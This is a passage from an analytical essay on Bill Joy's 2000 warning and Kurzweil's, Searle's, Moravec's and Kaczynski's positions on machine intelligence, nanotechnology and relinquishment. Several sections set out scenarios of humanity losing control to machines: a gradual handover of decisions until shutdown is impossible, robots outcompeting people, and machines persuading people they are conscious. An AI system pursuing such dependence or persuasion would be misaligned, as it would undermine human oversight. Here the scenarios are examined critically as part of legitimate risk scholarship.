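Kurzweil was optimistic mainly because he expected humans to merge with machines. Doctors were already using implants to treat deafness and Parkinson's disease. Later, he thought, nanobots in the brain would add memory and new connections, and would leave on command. People would adopt these additions a few at a time and would never face a day when the machines took over. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers.

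Kurzweil insisted that such a civilisation would still be human, since its intelligence would derive from human intelligence. But that partly depends on how he chose to define "human", and a mind's origin doesn't determine how it will treat others. In his picture of 2099, people without implants can't converse meaningfully with people who have them. He expected the greater minds to look after these people like "transcendent servants", using only a trivial part of their power. Vinge had made the same calculation about his willing slave. Needing so little power to help ordinary people removes one reason for neglecting them, but it doesn't give the greater minds a reason to care about them.

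Kurzweil expected longer life to come in two stages, the first of them medical. By his figures, progress had added a few days a year to life expectancy in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and almost half a year annually by 2001. He forecast that within a decade the gain would exceed a year every year, which would keep moving death further off. But much of the historical gain came from saving infants and children, which doesn't show that medicine can extend old age at the same pace.

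The second stage was to scan the whole brain and run the result on a computer. A person would then survive as what he called a "mind file" for as long as someone kept backups and moved them to new formats. He admitted that this was harder than it sounds, since a magnetic tape from a 1970 minicomputer, for example, was already difficult to read.

Kurzweil also acknowledged that, although a mind file would certainly preserve him for his friends, he couldn't show that he himself would survive. If technicians scanned him in his sleep and started the copy, the new Ray would claim to be Ray, but the old one would still be lying in bed and would object to being destroyed. Replacing his neurons a few at a time seems harmless, since he would feel like the same man at each step, yet the result is the same as copying him and then destroying the original. He noted that the atoms in a living body change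 constantly too, and left the puzzle open.

### Searle's objection

Searle thought the machine might not be conscious. Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999, he granted for the sake of argument everything Kurzweil predicted about computing power, but said it had no bearing on consciousness.

Searle's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He imagined a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks them up and passes other symbols back. With a good enough rule book, he will win games without understanding any chess. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules for symbols, so running the program can't give it understanding either. This was a new version of his Chinese Room, in which a man who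 knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by the same method.

Searle also distinguished simulating a process from duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza. Similarly, he thought a simulated brain would not be conscious unless it also had the brain's power to cause consciousness.

Kurzweil's letter and Searle's answer appeared in The New York Review of Books on 20 May. In the letter, Kurzweil replied that the man in the room is only one part of the system, like a computer's central processor. The understanding would be spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make, much as Kurzweil understood English although none of his neurons did. He added that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest the pizza, and that he was likewise proposing to build "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain.

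Searle answered that this phrase hides the problem. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in producing answers to sums, but it doesn't have the person's thoughts. He added that if the man can't get from the symbols to their meanings, the whole computer can't either.

Kurzweil was right that a whole can have abilities that none of its parts has, so the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system understands nothing. Searle's answer mostly restates his conclusion about the larger system. But Kurzweil didn't show that the system does understand. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, took Kurzweil's side and described the quarrel as a conflict between traditional philosophical intuitions and the new sciences of mind.

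Searle and Kurzweil disagreed less than their tone suggests. Searle thought a machine made of something other than neurons could in principle be conscious, if it duplicated what the brain does to produce consciousness. So he could accept an artificial neuron that did everything relevant a real one does. But he rejected the claim that running the right program on any computer was enough for consciousness, and Kurzweil needed that claim to be true if people were to survive as software.

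Searle's objection does little to weaken the forecast of powerful machines, because a machine without consciousness could still design other machines or win wars. It is a serious problem for the forecast that things will go well, because if the copies are not conscious, a population that gradually turns itself into software will die out, leaving behind machines that talk as if it had survived. Kurzweil conceded that no objective test can show whether a machine is conscious. He expected people to believe the machines anyway, because they would be clever and persuasive, but acknowledged that this was "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument". People would be making an irreversible choice based on the machines' claims to be conscious, which the machines could persuade them to believe whether or not they were true.

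### Poverty, disease and defence

Kurzweil also had faith in the general direction of change. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published online by Edge, he called evolution a "spiritual direction" because it moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love. He also said that no particular future was inevitable and that technology might bring suffering or liberation. He said elsewhere that his forecasts didn't depend on this view of evolution, but it helps explain why he welcomed the future they described.

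Kurzweil also made a more practical argument from history. Two centuries ago, he argued, 99 per cent of people lived short, poor and disease-filled lives, and a single misfortune could ruin them. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS drugs, and he expected it to make enormous gains against cancer. When Lanier worried that the rich would keep the benefits to themselves, Kurzweil answered that prices fall so fast that such technologies soon become almost free, as information on the web already had.

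Information is an unusually favourable example because another copy costs almost nothing, whereas a drug still has to be made in a factory and given in a clinic. Dertouzos pointed out that rapid technical progress had not brought AIDS under control in Africa, where there were millions of cases and the number was growing. If people had to pay for the merger, the order in which they got it could also matter more than the eventual fall in cost, because the first to enhance themselves would have a head start in everything else.

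Kurzweil expected defences to grow along with threats, and he offered computer viruses as a test case. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers responded with what he called an immune system, and he estimated that the damage came to much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, but said this strengthened his case. Because they aren't lethal, he argued, people release them more readily and take less trouble to stop them, and would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill on a large scale.

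But programmers usually learn to stop a virus by studying one that has already spread. This works because the damage is limited and they can restore lost files from backups. A defence against a lethal pathogen or a runaway nanobot might have to work the first time, before anyone had seen the attack. The merger of humans and machines would also give attackers a new target. Kurzweil himself warned that a government or an extremist group might put trillions of undetectable nanobots into a water supply to monitor and even control people's thoughts, or hack the ones already in their brains. People who depended on such machines to think would need their defences to work before they could recognise the attack.

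## How did Joy reach alarm from the same forecasts?

Joy took many of his forecasts from Kurzweil, and he also found the passage that troubled him most in Kurzweil's book. That passage describes how people could lose control of their future even if no machine attacked them.

### The passage Joy showed his friends

The passage describes a hypothetical future in which computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, so nobody needs to work. Either the machines make their own decisions, or people keep control of them.

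The author thought nobody could predict the result if machines made the decisions. He expected people to leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines made better ones, without people meaning to hand over power or machines seizing it. Eventually society would become too complex for human beings to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

The author thought that if people kept control, a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might keep everybody healthy and busy with hobbies, and offer treatment to anyone dissatisfied. People might then be happy, but they would have sunk to the status of domestic animals.

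Readers of the book have to turn the page to learn that the passage's author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He was a mathematician whose bombs had killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years, and he had forced two newspapers to print the manifesto that contains the passage. One of his bombs gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He began handing the book to friends and watching them discover who had written the passage.

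Joy was right to judge the argument separately from its author. *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a 2019 paper in *Bioethics*, does the same for the whole manifesto. It credits Kaczynski with some points but rejects his theory that industry has been terrible for humanity and that violence against it is justified, because the theory relies on highly implausible premises.

The first half of the passage is stronger. It doesn't depend on malice or a single blunder, because each decision that people hand over to machines is sensible to hand over at the time. The second half assumes that a tiny elite already controls the large systems and ignores the possibility that voters or many owners might control them. Joy quoted both halves without raising this objection.

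### Kurzweil's answer to Kaczynski

Kurzweil answered partly in his own voice and partly in a conversation with an imaginary reader. He admitted that he agreed with a surprising amount of the manifesto and thought the dependence it described already existed. In his view, few people would have noticed if every computer had stopped in 1960, but by 1999 the electricity, trains and telephones would have failed too.

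He also pointed out that automation had so far created more jobs than it destroyed. About a third of Americans had jobs in 1870, and about two thirds in 1998. But the new jobs needed more skill, and he expected that jobs would eventually need more skill than any unaided person could learn. This was one reason he thought people would have to merge with machines.

Merging with machines is a reasonable answer to the fear of drifting into dependence on them, because people who are part machine aren't handing their decisions to something else. But it doesn't prevent control by an elite, who could own the implants. In the book's imagined year 2009, public assistance and general affluence have "politically neutralized" an underclass that can't keep up with the demand for skill. Kaczynski had feared much the same outcome under an elite of soft-hearted liberals.

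Kaczynski wanted people to return to nature, and Kurzweil replied that there was too little nature left and too many people. Kaczynski judged that technology did more harm than good, while Kurzweil thought the gains were worth the risk, though he called this a belief he couldn't easily demonstrate. He most valued the expansion of the mind, which he considered a spiritual quest. His imaginary reader asks whether people are to risk the survival of the human race for this quest, and he answers, "Yeah, basically". Joy didn't quote this exchange, though it would have helped his case.

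### Moravec's marsupials

Joy found support for Kaczynski in an evolutionary argument in Moravec's book. He quotes Moravec's description of South America ten million years ago, when sea separated it from North America. Its mammals were marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus of Panama rose, and placental mammals came south. The placentals had only slightly more effective metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, but they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

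Moravec thought that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. This could happen even if the robots weren't hostile, because robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space and drive up the price of all three until people could no longer afford to live.

But unlike the marsupials, people would at first own the robot industries and profit from their growth. Moravec himself noted that governments could tax the robots' output and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. His argument therefore leads to extinction only if people lose their property or their control of government. That would require something like the drift Kaczynski described, so the two arguments are less independent than Joy made them seem.

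Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries over dinner with Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines and the engineer whose judgement he trusted most. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Understandably, this didn't reassure Joy, since Kaczynski had described just that process. Hillis expected roughly the same future as Joy but didn't mind it, and had said he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

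### The argument in order

Joy's essay moves between memoir, quotation and warning, and never sets out its reasoning step by step. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Computing power will keep growing for another thirty years, which will make intelligent robots possible by 2030. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology will advance over the same period.
2. The products of all three fields can copy themselves, so one accident or attack can spread far beyond the place where it began.
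3. People who want to use these technologies for destruction will need knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
4. Profit, competition and curiosity will carry the work forward unless people decide to stop it.
5. People can't design complex systems well enough to rule out disaster, and defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.
6. Longer life and greater wealth aren't worth a serious risk of human extinction.

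*Conclusion:* people should give up the technologies that are too dangerous, and limit their pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

Joy was most afraid of power spreading to anybody with the right knowledge, whereas Kaczynski and Moravec described it collecting in the machines, a small elite or the robot industries. A government that watched every laboratory closely enough to catch a lone attacker might reduce the danger Joy feared most, but it would also give a ruling elite more of the control that Kaczynski feared. Joy used Kaczynski's passage to introduce his warning but didn't discuss this tension.

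### Molecular electronics and the million

Joy had designed microprocessors, and until 1999 he expected Moore's law to last only until about 2010. He wasn't sure that a new technology would arrive in time to replace the silicon chip. Searle had doubted this too, remarking in The New York Review of Books that Kurzweil's confidence in a successor rested on laws Kurzweil had invented. Joy changed his mind for a better reason. Hasslacher told him about molecular electronics, in which single atoms and molecules would replace the transistors printed on silicon. If this worked, Joy thought, progress could match or beat Moore's law for another thirty years.

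The same news revived Joy's fear of assemblers. He had told a nanotechnology conference in 1989 that scientists couldn't ignore the ethics of their work. Now he reread Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. A molecular switch controls a current, whereas an assembler would build things, but Joy connected the two through investment. He expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within a decade and to draw money into every kind of nanotechnology. That made assemblers more likely but didn't show that they were possible.

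His estimate that machines would be a million times as powerful by 2030 assumes a doubling every eighteen months. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, an article about Joy's warning, used a doubling every two years. He wrote that personal computers had kept to this rate for twenty years, which would make them 1,024 times as fast. But by his own figures, processors had gone from 4.77 megahertz in 1981 to about 1,000 in 2000, which is a factor of about 210, or one doubling every two and a half years. (Clock speed understates the improvement, because later chips also did more in each cycle.)

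Over thirty years, these differences become very large. The last column of the table uses Kurzweil's estimate that $1,000 of computing in 2000 had about an eight-millionth of the brain's power.

| Time to double | Doublings, 2000 to 2030 | Growth in computing power | $1,000 of computing in 2030, compared with one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 | 32,768 times | about 1/240 |
| 18 months (Joy's million) | 20 | 1,048,576 times | about 1/8 |
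| 12 months | 30 | 1,073,741,824 times | about 130 times |

Joy's millionfold increase in computing power would leave an ordinary computer three doublings, or a factor of eight, short of the brain. That gap hardly matters, since Kurzweil acknowledged that his comparison might be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. If power doubled only every two years, however, the computer of 2030 would be about eight doublings short, and the intelligent robot would not arrive until the 2040s.

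Like Dertouzos, Lanier (2000), in *Excerpts from “One Half of a Manifesto”*, questioned whether better hardware was bringing better software. The question applies equally to Joy's pessimism. Joy wrote that software was fragile and clearly lacked the ability to "think", yet he moved from the growth of computing power to an intelligent robot in a single sentence.

He then wrote that it was "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself. This is plausible for a program, which can copy itself in seconds onto any computer that will run it. But a robot with a body would also need metals, energy and a factory, which intelligence alone doesn't supply.

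### Why these weapons would be different

The most original part of Joy's essay compares genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but one "bot" can become many. He had seen runaway copying on computer networks, where at worst it could disable a machine or bring down a network, and he warned that the new technologies would bring it into the physical world.

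Joy also suggested that self-replication might be harder to control than people thought. His evidence was an article in *Nature* by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids, that helps produce more of itself. But a molecule that does this in a laboratory is very different from one that can find its own raw materials outdoors. Living pathogens are much better evidence, since they already spread without help.

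The other difference was access. Building a nuclear weapon required closely guarded information and materials that were almost impossible to get, and chemical and biological weapons usually took large programmes. Joy wrote of the new technologies that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and warned of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

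Joy took his picture of such a person from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his family to a senseless murder, goes mad and releases a disease that kills selectively. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. He had other concerns about genetic engineering, such as the creation of unequal human species, but he worried most about a plague of this kind.

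Self-replication and easy access make each other more dangerous. Kaczynski had to build every bomb himself, which limited how many people he could hurt. Someone who released a replicator would have to make only the first one, so the number of people able to make one would matter a great deal. Joy gave no figures, but suppose that one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one is willing is about 0.1 per cent. If a million have it, the chance is about 63 per cent. The danger can therefore grow greatly even if people become no more violent.

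Joy's claim is weakest where it says that knowledge "alone" is enough, because someone with a recipe for a pathogen still needs equipment, ingredients and practical skill to make it. Kurzweil's 1999 warning about pathogens made in university laboratories was more careful, since it mentioned equipment as well as knowledge. Joy gave no example of a small group that had come close to causing mass destruction through knowledge alone.

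In his book, Kurzweil also anticipated what Joy wrote about nanotechnology as a weapon. Both men say that an attacker wouldn't have to be suicidal, because the device could be designed to act only in a particular area, and Joy adds that it might affect only people of a certain genetic type. The similarity supports Kurzweil's claim that Joy had learned of the dangers from his book. Kurzweil later told The Register's *TechScape* (2005) that he and Joy had written a newspaper article criticising the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome, so they agreed that some knowledge was too dangerous to put on the web.

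Kurzweil and Joy disagreed more about accidents. Kurzweil believed that engineers could make an accidental explosion of nanobots unlikely. He cited the software in autopilots and life-support systems, and the tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, none of which had ever gone off by mistake. He conceded that this was "not entirely convincing", especially from a developer whose own products sometimes crashed.

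### Momentum and unreliable machines

Joy didn't expect the companies developing these technologies to restrain themselves, because they were competing for very large profits. He used the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, to show that research can also gather speed without a profit motive.

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had led the scientific work because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought the effort should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for going on, so that the United Nations, which was about to be formed, would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason a bit strange and thought it more likely that the project continued because it had momentum and the first test was close.

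The physicists had also continued their work despite a risk to everyone. Edward Teller's calculation had raised the fear that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller later said he could rule it out completely. After Hiroshima, the physicists felt strongly that nobody should use another bomb, but the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

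This history shows that people can continue dangerous work after their original reason for it has gone, but it is less useful as a guide to genetics or nanotechnology. The bomb was a single wartime project, and it was within months of success when the physicists debated stopping. In 2000 many companies were working on the technologies Joy feared without a war to drive them, and most of the dangerous products were still decades away, so people had far more time to reconsider.

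Joy replied that they might not notice when the time ran out. The atomic scientists had faced a large and difficult last step, the test itself, and everyone involved knew when it was coming. He thought the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly, like the news that scientists had cloned a mammal. Vinge had similarly described researchers setting off the Singularity while making small adjustments.

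Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and thought they were "not nearly there yet". He concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He saw the same failing outside computing. Doctors had bred resistant bacteria by overusing antibiotics, and attempts to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with DDT had left mosquitoes that could survive it. He argued that one change to a complex system sets off others that are hard to foresee.

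But bad engineering would also delay the danger. If people can barely make a word processor work, they will struggle to build an intelligent robot or an assembler. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to the essay, makes this argument about replicators, claiming that nobody had built one in the half century since von Neumann described the first model of machine self-replication, and that designing one able to "go wild" is harder still.

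Joy's argument therefore holds only if engineers are skilled enough to build replicators but not skilled enough to control them. That is quite possible, but it is a narrower range of ability than he acknowledged. It is most plausible for genetic engineering, where nature has already made the replicators and a biologist only has to alter one. Engineers would have to invent self-replicating robots and assemblers from scratch, and might learn a good deal about controlling them in the process.

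### Leslie's odds and Kurzweil's

Joy relied on two other people's estimates of the size of the danger. In his 1996 book *The End of the World*, the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy gives page numbers for Leslie but no source for Kurzweil's words.

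These estimates can both be true, although one sounds pessimistic and the other optimistic. A chance of survival above 50 per cent means a risk below 50 per cent, so any risk from 30 per cent to just under 50 fits both. Someone who put the risk at 45 per cent, one and a half times Leslie's minimum, could honestly repeat Kurzweil's words. Kurzweil's phrase would also fit a risk of one per cent, so we can't tell from it how much danger he saw, only that he wasn't willing to promise much.

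Joy didn't say what period Leslie's figure covers. If it covers one century, people alive now face a large share of the risk. If it covers five centuries and the danger is the same in each, the risk per century is only about 7 per cent, since 0.93 to the fifth power is about 0.7. Kurzweil's phrase has no clear period either, and "making it through" might mean avoiding extinction or avoiding any great catastrophe.

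In a note, Joy adds that Leslie thought the risk substantially higher for anyone who accepts the Doomsday Argument of the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter reasoned that people should hesitate to believe they are among the very earliest humans who will ever live. Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity will either die out after 200 billion births or last for 20 trillion, and that someone starts by giving early extinction a 30 per cent chance. Everyone alive today is among the first 200 billion. That is true of all humans if humanity dies out early, but of only one in a hundred if it lasts. The chance of early extinction then rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 98 per cent. Many readers will suspect that something is wrong with the argument, but Leslie's 30 per cent doesn't depend on it.

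Both men's figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they had thought hard about the question, and Joy was entitled to find their figures alarming. Leslie's 30 per cent is a hundred thousand times the risk in the revised calculation before the first atomic test. Even if his figure was too high by a factor of a thousand, the danger would still be much greater than the one that had worried the physicists.

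### Whether immortality is worth the risk

The first five steps of Joy's argument are factual claims that evidence could prove wrong, but the sixth is a value judgement. Someone could accept all his forecasts and still think, as Kurzweil did, that the possible gains justified the danger.

Joy had two reasons for rejecting near-immortality as a goal. He doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and wrote that "our humanity may well be lost". He also thought other goals were better. The French writer Jacques Attali had described four utopias, which he called Eternity, Liberty, Equality and Fraternity. Joy saw Kurzweil's future as a technological version of Eternity and preferred Fraternity, because it alone connects one person's happiness with everyone else's. He found a similar ideal in the Dalai Lama, who argued that neither material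 progress nor the power that comes from knowledge makes people happy.

Kurzweil wasn't necessarily wrong to want a longer life, but people who had no wish to become machines would face the same danger of extinction. Taking a large risk to live longer is much harder to defend when it endangers everyone else than when it endangers only the person who chose it. Joy raised a related question about proposals to escape into space, asking who would take responsibility for the people left behind.

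Joy concludes from the danger that the research should be given up, but he doesn't compare the risks of continuing it with the risks of giving it up. Leslie's 30 per cent is the risk of extinction from any cause, which would include nuclear war. Giving up nanotechnology would remove only part of that risk, and would also cause deaths if it delayed new medicines. Kurzweil's book mentions an old woman with crumbling bones and a cancer patient whom such research might save. Joy's case would be very strong if giving up the research cut the risk from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, but much weaker if it cut the risk only to 28 per cent, and the essay doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

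## Should dangerous research be given up?

Joy argued for relinquishment by elimination. He considered two other ways of surviving the new technologies, leaving Earth and building defences, and judged each undesirable, unachievable or both. His argument works only if relinquishment is itself desirable and achievable.

### Escape and shields

Joy wrote that some serious people already wanted humanity to leave Earth quickly, using von Neumann probes, machines that would travel from star to star and copy themselves on the way. He thought leaving would almost certainly be necessary in five billion years, and might be necessary by about 2050 if Kurzweil and Moravec were right. But he suspected that the danger would come along too, or follow later. He did not mention that the probes would themselves be self-replicating robots, one of the dangers people would be leaving Earth to escape.

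Joy argued against defensive shields by comparing them to the system the Reagan administration proposed in the 1980s to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of the project, thought that local defences, at vast expense, might let through "only" a few per cent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. He thought a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that developing it would produce far worse weapons as a by-product. Joy thought the same would be true of defences against genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

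Missiles are a misleading comparison for things that spread. If a few per cent of a nuclear arsenal got past a defence, they would still destroy many cities, but an epidemic dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and a vaccine prevents 70 per cent of those infections. Each case then causes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. An imperfect defence can therefore work against something that spreads, provided it's ready in time. Joy doubted that it would be, but gave no estimate of how long a defence would take.

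Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators, acting as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, accepted that attackers might turn such a system against itself, but replied that the human immune system has the same flaw and is still very useful. However, immune systems evolved over enormous numbers of animals, and an animal with a bad one died without taking its species with it, whereas engineers would have only one biosphere on which to test a planetary shield.

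### What Joy asked for

Joy knew he was challenging very old values. He quoted Aristotle's remark that all men by nature desire to know, and he acknowledged that society values open access to information. But if the unlimited pursuit of knowledge now threatened everyone with extinction, he thought common sense required people to reconsider it.

Joy expected enforcement to be difficult but possible. In his view, governments had faced a simpler problem in 1945, because they could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well and could detect the radioactivity from a test. Military and commercial work on the new technologies is harder to separate. Joy argued that the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one, the harder it is to verify that nobody is doing it. Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as physical sites, on an unprecedented scale. He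 expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and thought companies would need new protection for their intellectual property before they would accept such openness.

Scientists and engineers would also adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and would report violations even at high personal risk. Joy saw this as an answer to Hans Bethe, a senior surviving member of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. An oath wouldn't restrain the extreme individuals Joy feared most, but it might help to catch them, since even a lone attacker has usually had teachers, colleagues and suppliers who could notice something wrong.

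Joy didn't list what people should give up. He wrote only that they might understand what to relinquish if they could agree, as a species, on what they wanted. He didn't mean all genetic engineering, because he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But many readers took him to mean whole fields. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) presents him as opposing any development of Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, and reports that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama had joined his call for a moratorium.

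The vagueness about what to forbid comes partly from Joy's own analysis. He believed that great danger builds up through a series of small advances, each sensible on its own. If so, no single advance is obviously the one to forbid. An early ban would stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting may mean missing the dangerous step.

### The biological-weapons precedent

Joy found hope in the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he called a "shining example of relinquishment". President Nixon announced the decision in 1969 without demanding anything in return, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made the ban international. In Joy's account, the weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states, terrorists and others could then copy them easily. The United States would therefore be safer if it didn't develop them.

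The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the truth only in 1992. Joy's essay doesn't mention any of this, although it was public knowledge by 2000. Jacobstein cites the treaty as a warning about bans, writing that countries were violating it on a massive scale "even before the ink was dry".

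The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention badly undermines Joy's hopes for verification. He wrote that work under the convention had already prepared the way for it, but the convention had no inspectors. Negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect its companies' confidential information. Joy had foreseen that obstacle for commercial technology, but it helped block inspections even for weapons that almost every government condemned.

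The violation does less to weaken the American reason for stopping, which didn't depend on Soviet honesty. If developing a weapon mainly gives weaker enemies something to copy, a country may be better off without it even when its chief rival cheats. This is a good answer to Vinge's claim that a ban only ensures that someone else gets the technology first, because developing it first sometimes lets everyone else get it.

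But the United States continued biological research after it gave up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention permits research for peaceful and protective purposes, and biotechnology grew into a large industry after it took effect. A similar rule for nanotechnology would ban certain products but allow research to continue, which is much closer to Kurzweil's position than to the one he attributed to Joy.

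Joy also described a broader attempt at relinquishment. After the war, Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that nations hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. The American financier Bernard Baruch added conventional sanctions and presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but it was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Joy blamed the plan's failure on American politics and distrust on both sides. He thought nuclear weapons were a simpler problem than genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, so this history gives little reason to expect that a broad agreement on those technologies would succeed.

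### Kurzweil's objections

In his October 2000 reply, Kurzweil said the real question was how broadly to relinquish technology. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all of it, and Joy, as Kurzweil understood him, wanted to renounce whole fields. Kurzweil would forbid only particular dangerous designs, an approach he called fine-grained relinquishment.

Kurzweil's first objection to a broader ban was that it would prolong suffering. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might one day misuse the same techniques. His question overstated what Joy asked for, but a ban that inspectors could enforce might have to cover useful medical research because they couldn't tell it apart from the dangerous kind.

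Kurzweil also thought that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations. Like Vinge's argument from competition, this argument is much weaker if rivals can check that everyone has stopped, so its strength depends on whether Joy's inspectors could make that possible.

Kurzweil's third objection was that the good and bad uses of technology are entangled. He quoted an unnamed "observer" who argued that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a rich society that can pay for its equipment, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad ones. He revealed that the observer was Kaczynski only after quoting him, as he had done in the book, where the revelation startled Joy. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski about the entanglement but not about the remedy. He added that nobody could cancel nanotechnology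 as if it were a single project, because it was the result of miniaturisation in every branch of technology.

Taken literally, Kaczynski's argument would also defeat Kurzweil's remedy. If people can't remove any bad part of technology, they can't remove dangerous designs either. Kurzweil's position requires that whole fields be too entangled to separate, but that individual designs can be given up on their own. This is often reasonable, since researchers in neighbouring fields share instruments and knowledge, while a particular machine may have a safe substitute, but it has to be shown for each design.

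His fourth objection was that a ban would drive research underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and give terrorists and other irresponsible people "a monopoly on deadly expertise". The Soviet programme shows that a powerful state can do such work in secret. But for small groups, this objection conflicts with his previous one. If advanced technology depends on a whole society of universities, suppliers and specialists, a few people in hiding will struggle to advance it. They are most dangerous when researchers working openly have already published nearly everything they need. The objection is therefore stronger against late bans than early ones, because a ban at that point would mainly stop the people working on defences.

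The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, put numbers on the same objection in its guidelines for nanotechnology. It warned that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Such a ban could still be safer than none. If 10,000 laboratories each have a one in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 per cent. A ban that closes all but one of them cuts this to 5 per cent, even if the remaining laboratory is a thousand times as dangerous as the others were. These figures are invented, and a ban could increase the danger if the closed laboratories would have produced a good defence.

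Kurzweil had called Joy's remedy totalitarian, yet his own list of protections included regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He pointed out that intelligence agencies already used computers to pick out words in large numbers of telephone calls. Narrow bans would let inspectors leave more ordinary research alone, but someone would still have to find people secretly building forbidden designs. Both men therefore expected safety to require some loss of privacy, and neither set a limit on that loss.

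### Machines that can't copy themselves alone

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment came from the Foresight guidelines. Drexler, Merkle and ten others began drafting them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay appeared. The first public version came out on 14 June 2000, according to the Foresight Institute's press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

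At a session in May 2000, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. The proposal is surprising because a note in his essay cites an analysis by David Forrest, who reasoned that no developer could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology at all. Insurance could make companies more careful about smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover a loss that large.

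The guidelines' central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They suggest making a device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or giving it a built-in date on which it stops working. They also suggest encrypting its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole thing. This would keep the device from evolving, because evolution requires copies that differ slightly and still work.

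Another safeguard is Merkle's broadcast architecture, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes in detail. Living things carry a complete set of plans for themselves, and so would Drexler's original assembler. In Merkle's design, a central computer holds the plans and broadcasts instructions to many simple constructors. Each constructor carries out one instruction at a time and never stores the plans, so it can't make anything if it drifts out of range. This also makes the constructors simpler to build and lets their operators switch them quickly to a new product.

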